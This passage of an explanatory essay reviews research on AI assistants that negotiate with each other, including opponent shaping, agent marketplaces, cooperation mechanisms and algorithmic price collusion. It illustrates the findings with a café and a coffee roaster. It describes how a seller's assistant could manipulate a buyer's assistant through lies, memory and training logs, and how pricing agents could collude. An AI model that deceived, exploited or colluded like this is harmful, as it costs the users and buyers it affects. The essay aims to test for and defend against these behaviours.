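Small-agent training is not always reliable either. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce earlier methods before comparing them with their own. They failed in all six attempts to reproduce the original small-network result for Advantage Alignment in the prisoner's dilemma. With COALA-PG, a method from Meulemans and colleagues, they reproduced the extortion of naive learners but not the original cooperation in a mixed group of agents.

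Lee and colleagues had to rebuild both methods because no code had been released for either experiment, and a missing detail could explain the failures. Even so, the case for language models depends on the second result, which they failed to reproduce. Weis and colleagues got cooperation from a mixed pool, but they had tuned the settings of one of their two methods, and some of them had also worked on COALA-PG. An independent reproduction with small agents would take few resources and would be a useful first step before anyone tries the recipe on a large model.

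### Discovered update rules

Lee and colleagues' own method tests something that ShapeLLM did not, which is whether a learned way of shaping transfers to new learners and games. Earlier methods such as LOLA use a formula to turn experience into a change of policy. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to make that change, and called the result DUOS, for Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping. In the prisoner's dilemma, it works like this:

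1. The agent plays a match of 20 rounds. Its policy gives a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.
2. For each of these five situations, the rule receives the share of rounds spent there, the co-player's rate of cooperation, and the agent's own probability of cooperating and average reward.
3. The rule adjusts each of the agent's five probabilities. One adjustment can raise a probability of 50% to at most about 73%.
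4. The agent plays the next match with its new policy.

The rule also keeps a memory across matches and receives the agent's payoff table, so it can run in another game without retraining. Once trained, the rule doesn't need the co-player's policy or rewards.

Lee and colleagues trained the rule by applying it to new agents with random policies over series of 100 matches. The co-players were copies, naive learners, constant cooperators and constant defectors, and later agents trained to exploit the rule. The rule's reward was the agent's own score, except against copies, where it was the average of both players' scores. DUOS cooperated with its copies in 99.8% of the final rounds, but because the reward was shared in those matches, the result does not show that self-interest alone leads to cooperation.

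DUOS exploited a naive learner in the familiar way. By the end of 50 matches, the learner cooperated in about 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the series with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. DUOS's influence therefore came from how it changed its policy over time. This makes it more doubtful that a frozen copy of ShapeLLM's shaper could steer a new learner.

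The rule transferred well to unfamiliar learners. In a tournament, it played against a naive learner that took larger steps than any it had trained with, and against seven entrants that used other methods. DUOS had the highest average, 2.18 points a round, where the possible payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. It would still have come first, with 1.93, without the games against the naive learner. In six of the eight pairings it scored less than its co-player, by at most 0.27 points.

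Transfer to new games was weaker. With the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS came third of seven in Chicken and fifth of seven in the stag hunt. Its average score in Chicken was 1.52, almost the same as the naive learner's 1.53. It exploited the naive learner, 3.51 points to 1.74, and cooperated with copies of itself. But M-FOS and SHAPER did not swerve, and DUOS mostly crashed into them, scoring about 0.1 points a round. In a tournament without SHAPER, a rule trained on Chicken scored 2.11, compared with 1.81 for the transferred rule.

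The experiments used no language models, and the rule would need a different form to train one, because five probabilities cannot describe a language model's behaviour once it reads messages or a long history. Lee and colleagues built a more suitable version for a grid game in which players collect coins. It multiplies each part of an ordinary reinforcement-learning update by a number between −1 and 1 that depends on which coins the players last collected. The same operation could in principle control updates to a language model's adapter.

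In the coin game, however, the version that could be adapted to language models did not learn to shape its co-player. Its learned multipliers all stayed between 0.99 and 1.00, so the rule had become ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues suspect that rescaling an ordinary update is too limited to shape a co-player. The version that transferred between games has no direct use for language models.

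## What does this mean for deployed assistants that deal with one another?

Assistants that deal with one another repeatedly might learn to cooperate, but one might learn to take advantage of another. The evidence for both comes from agents trained in games. The studies closest to deployment put existing models into simulated markets, large groups and one small real market, and none retrained an agent on its own dealings.

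### Three routes of influence

A café's assistant, for example, might buy a sack of coffee every week from a roaster's assistant. The sack is worth $120 to the café and costs the roaster $80 to supply. Both gain at any price in between, and $100 splits the gain equally. There are three ways that dealing with the roaster can change how the café's assistant behaves.

| Route | Who could influence it | How fast it works | Closest experiments |
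|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The other assistant, and anyone whose text the assistant reads | Within one message, until the conversation ends | Agents trained against frozen models; agent marketplaces |
| Stored memory | The same people, plus the user and whoever decides what the assistant saves | From one negotiation to the next, until someone deletes the memory | Extortion of frozen networks; repeated games in which fixed models see past play |
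| Later training on logs | The developer, and each counterpart according to its share of the logs | When the developer releases a new version, which then affects every user | ShapeLLM; new learners trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents |

Suppose the roaster's assistant falsely claims that a bad harvest has raised its costs to $105. If the café's assistant believes this, it offers $112.50 to split the remaining gain. The lie costs the café $12.50 that week. In a new conversation, the café's assistant would start from what it knew before.

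The lie does more damage if the assistant saves a note about the roaster's costs, because next week's negotiation then starts from $112.50. The roaster can also steer the assistant without lying. It could give $5 off whenever the assistant accepts the first price, and nothing when it haggles. After two months, the notes show that haggling has never earned a discount, and the roaster can start raising its first price. The assistant is still adapting in context, so a tester checking for weight changes must clear its memory as well as start a new conversation.

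Training on logs could make the assistant accept every seller's first offer, even when its memory is empty. But a small seller has little reason to aim for this. Suppose the developer trains on one week's 10,000 negotiations, and that if every seller gave $5 off for quick acceptance that week, the new version would pay $4 more per sack. Suppose also that each seller's influence is proportional to its share of the logs. A seller with 1% of the negotiations would spend $500 on discounts, raise later prices by 4 cents and earn back $4 a week, so it would break even after 125 weeks. A seller with half the negotiations would spend $25,000, raise prices by $2 and earn back $10,000 a week, so it would break even in two and a half weeks. One company whose selling assistant works for many shops could have a share that large.

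The learner in ShapeLLM got all its training data from one co-player, so the experiment is better evidence of what a dominant seller could do than of the risk from an ordinary seller.

### Agent marketplaces

The one real market is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had a budget of $100. Each agent worked from instructions based on a short interview with the employee it represented, and nobody intervened once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

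Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, though only one counted. In two of them, every employee had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20.

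Employees with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on average. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them. If people had no real preference, a result at least that favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six.

If the developer of the café's assistant trained it on logs with owners' ratings as the reward, an assistant that paid $112.50 might score as well as one that paid $100, in which case training would not correct the overpayment. Anthropic describes no training during the week, so the price gap shows what a stronger negotiator can gain without a change to any model's weights. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which also compared existing models, reports the same pattern in simulated consumer negotiations,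 where more capable agents earned more as sellers and saved more as buyers.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) also used existing models, but simulated a larger market in which customers' assistants search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for orders. The best models came close to the greatest possible total benefit, but only under ideal search conditions, and results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

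If the café asked three roasters for quotes, the fastest to reply might therefore win with a worse price, without needing to know anything about how the café's assistant adapts. While assistants have weaknesses this simple, sellers have little need for the more elaborate methods of opponent shaping.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

A marketplace can also change the rules so that selfish assistants have a reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this with six models, counting one with and without reasoning as two, each told to maximise its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pot that benefits everyone.

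With repetition, the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round, much as the café and the roaster expect to trade next week. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. With mediation, players can let a mediator choose their move by a public rule. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With contracts, players agree in advance on payments that depend on their moves.

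In the table, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best. The models' shares of the population change, but the models do not learn.

| Mechanism | Mixed population | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not tested |
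| Reputation, plus the records of earlier partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts work by changing the payoffs. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose they agree that a lone defector will pay its partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is better whatever the other player does. The café and the roaster could agree on a similar penalty for late delivery, but someone would have to enforce it.

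Repetition needs no enforcement, so its rise to 99% is encouraging for assistants that trade every week. But that result comes from choosing among fixed models. Tewolde and colleagues did not test agents fine-tuned for these games, and an agent trained to exploit the others might do better than any model in the table. The researchers prove that all four mechanisms make cooperation possible among rational players, but everyone defecting is still an equilibrium.

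Reputation did worst, partly because the models rarely rewarded good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. A roaster with these models as customers would gain little from a good reputation.

### A few persistent defectors

Some agents in a market may never cooperate. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 104 agents play a five-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with five of them instructed to defect every time. When all the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cooperation fell from 95.4% of moves without the defectors to 83.0% with them. With GLM-4.7, it fell from 77.9% to 65.4%.

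These rates include the defectors' own moves, which account for part of the fall. If all the agents played equally often, the other 99 GPT-5.5 agents cooperated in about 87% of their moves. They would have met a defector in about 5% of their games, and always defecting in those games would have lowered their cooperation rate only to about 91%, so they probably cooperated less with each other too. For GLM-4.7, the other agents' cooperation rate was about 69%, compared with the 74% expected if they had defected only against defectors. Chen and colleagues averaged only three runs, so the size of the drop in cooperation among the other agents is uncertain.

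The models' weights stayed fixed, but each agent carried its memory from one round to the next. In the same way, a few dishonest suppliers could make the café's assistant less generous towards an honest roaster, giving the roaster less reason to stay honest. Keeping separate notes on each supplier might reduce this effect, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Agents that read each other's code

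Assistants could establish trust by showing each other their rules before they trade. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it moves. The café's program might offer $100 if the roaster's program would accept that price, and $85 if it would hold out for more. A self-interested roaster could anticipate this and submit a program that accepts $100.

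Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand such programs. The models read the code of 239 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced almost all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

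Agents built on the Kimi-K2 model then wrote programs to play against each other. The agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds, each time after seeing the co-player's previous program and the results. Some were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the co-player, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents gained only a moderate advantage over the honest ones.

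The agents adapted in context, without any change to their weights. After the first round, only about 10% of their programs showed no reaction to the co-player's previous program. When the researchers simulated selection among the three types, the ordinary payoff maximisers took over in a coin-collecting game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-honest population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so open code did not ensure that honest agents would prevail.

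The café and the roaster could use this method only if each were bound to run the program it had shown, because neither can predict from the other's program what the language model behind it will write next week.

### Cooperation or manipulation

On the hopeful reading, assistants that can influence each other can cooperate without a central authority. The café's assistant pays a fair price because the roaster's assistant responds well to it, and the roaster's assistant charges a fair price because it would otherwise lose later sales. Training can produce this kind of relationship, as it did with Piche and colleagues' reciprocal agents and the small networks that moved from mutual extortion to cooperation.

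The same ability to influence a co-player may also be a cause for concern. Suppose the roaster's developer trains its assistant against thousands of buyers' assistants, while the café's assistant learns naively from its own sales. The roaster's assistant might then push the price to $118. The café would still gain $2 by buying, so an assistant that looked only at this deal would accept.

Whether assistants cooperate or manipulate one another depends largely on both sides' ability to adapt and retaliate. The evidence for cooperation comes mostly from agents trained in the same way, but commercial assistants will often differ in strength, as Opus and Haiku did. Manipulation is therefore the more immediate concern for users whose assistant is the weaker one.

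Competition limits how much a manipulator can take. If another roaster sells the same coffee for $100, an assistant that compares prices will not pay $118. But the assistant has to keep comparing, and ShapeLLM's learner had probably almost stopped trying the alternative.

### When sellers cooperate

Cooperation between sellers' assistants can harm buyers. Suppose two roasters sell to the same 100 cafés. Each café buys one sack a week from the cheaper roaster, and the cafés split evenly if the prices are equal. A sack still costs $80 to supply. If both roasters charge $85, each earns $250 a week. If both charge $115, each earns $1,750 a week, and the cafés together pay $3,000 more.

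A roaster that cuts its price to $110 wins every customer and earns $3,000 that week, a gain of $1,250. If its rival responds by cutting to $85 and the first roaster has to match, the first roaster earns $250 the next week instead of $1,750, which more than cancels the gain. For the roasters, cooperating means charging the high price, and reciprocity sustains it. They don't need to exchange messages, because each can see what the other charges.

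*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models set prices above the competitive level in simulated markets without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high prices went. The models' weights were fixed, and the agents adapted by reading past prices and their own notes, so a seller's assistant could learn to collude through stored memory alone.

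Training could have the same result. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bertrand and colleagues that Q-learners, a simple kind of reinforcement learner, can collude in the iterated prisoner's dilemma when they train against themselves. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that their methods could support collusion. For example, a contract that makes two roasters keep a promise to each other would work just as well if they had promised to charge $115.

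Advantage Alignment doesn't prevent this either, because its extra term counts only the advantages of the players in the training game. If two sellers' assistants train together and the buyers are just part of the environment, the rule gives no weight to what buyers lose. The café's assistant needs a third seller willing to charge less, because it can't solve the problem by reciprocating with either roaster.

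### Practical measures

There is direct evidence that testing an assistant against agents trained to exploit it can reveal weaknesses. Piche and colleagues found weaknesses in two frozen models this way. They found none in their Advantage Alignment agents, though a stronger attacker might.

Those tests covered single games. To test the effect of stored memory, a developer would need to run the weekly negotiation for several simulated months without clearing the assistant's notes. To test the effect of training on logs, the developer would need to retrain a copy of the assistant on the resulting conversations and check whether it pays more. Both tests should measure price, because the employees in Anthropic's market did not notice when they got worse deals.

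The evidence for limiting what an assistant remembers is indirect. When Tewolde and colleagues varied how many past rounds the models saw in the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated more with shorter records under the reputation rules, but record length made little difference under repetition. Assistants may therefore need only a short history to cooperate. But these tests did not vary whether any of the information was manipulative. A short history also would not stop the roaster from rewarding quick acceptance if the assistant still remembered last week's discount.

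A more targeted policy would save what the assistant can verify, such as prices paid and delivery dates, and leave out the roaster's claims about its costs. The assistant could also compare each first offer with other sellers' prices to see whether the "discount" was real. These precautions follow from how the manipulation works, but none of the studies of agent markets or repeated games has tested them.

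If a developer keeps negotiation logs out of training, sellers cannot use them to shape the assistant, but the assistant cannot learn anything useful from them either. A developer could instead cap the share of logs that comes from any one seller, though this is also untested. In the example above, a cap of 1% would make the discount scheme a poor investment even for the largest seller, provided that it could not pose as many small sellers.

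There is good evidence that reciprocal policies work in short two-player games if agents learn them in training. A prompt alone was not enough for Piche and colleagues' small model. In Anthropic's market, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on sale prices once Anthropic accounted for asking prices. A café owner who tells a weak assistant to be firm may therefore get little protection.

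Real negotiations also make it harder to tell when to retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection is obvious, but a roaster that raises its price may be greedy or responding to a bad harvest. An assistant could lose a good supplier if it punishes every increase, but it is easy to deceive if it accepts every explanation. A policy that protects the café's assistant from a greedy roaster could also help two roasters keep prices high, so developers should test reciprocal assistants as competing sellers too.
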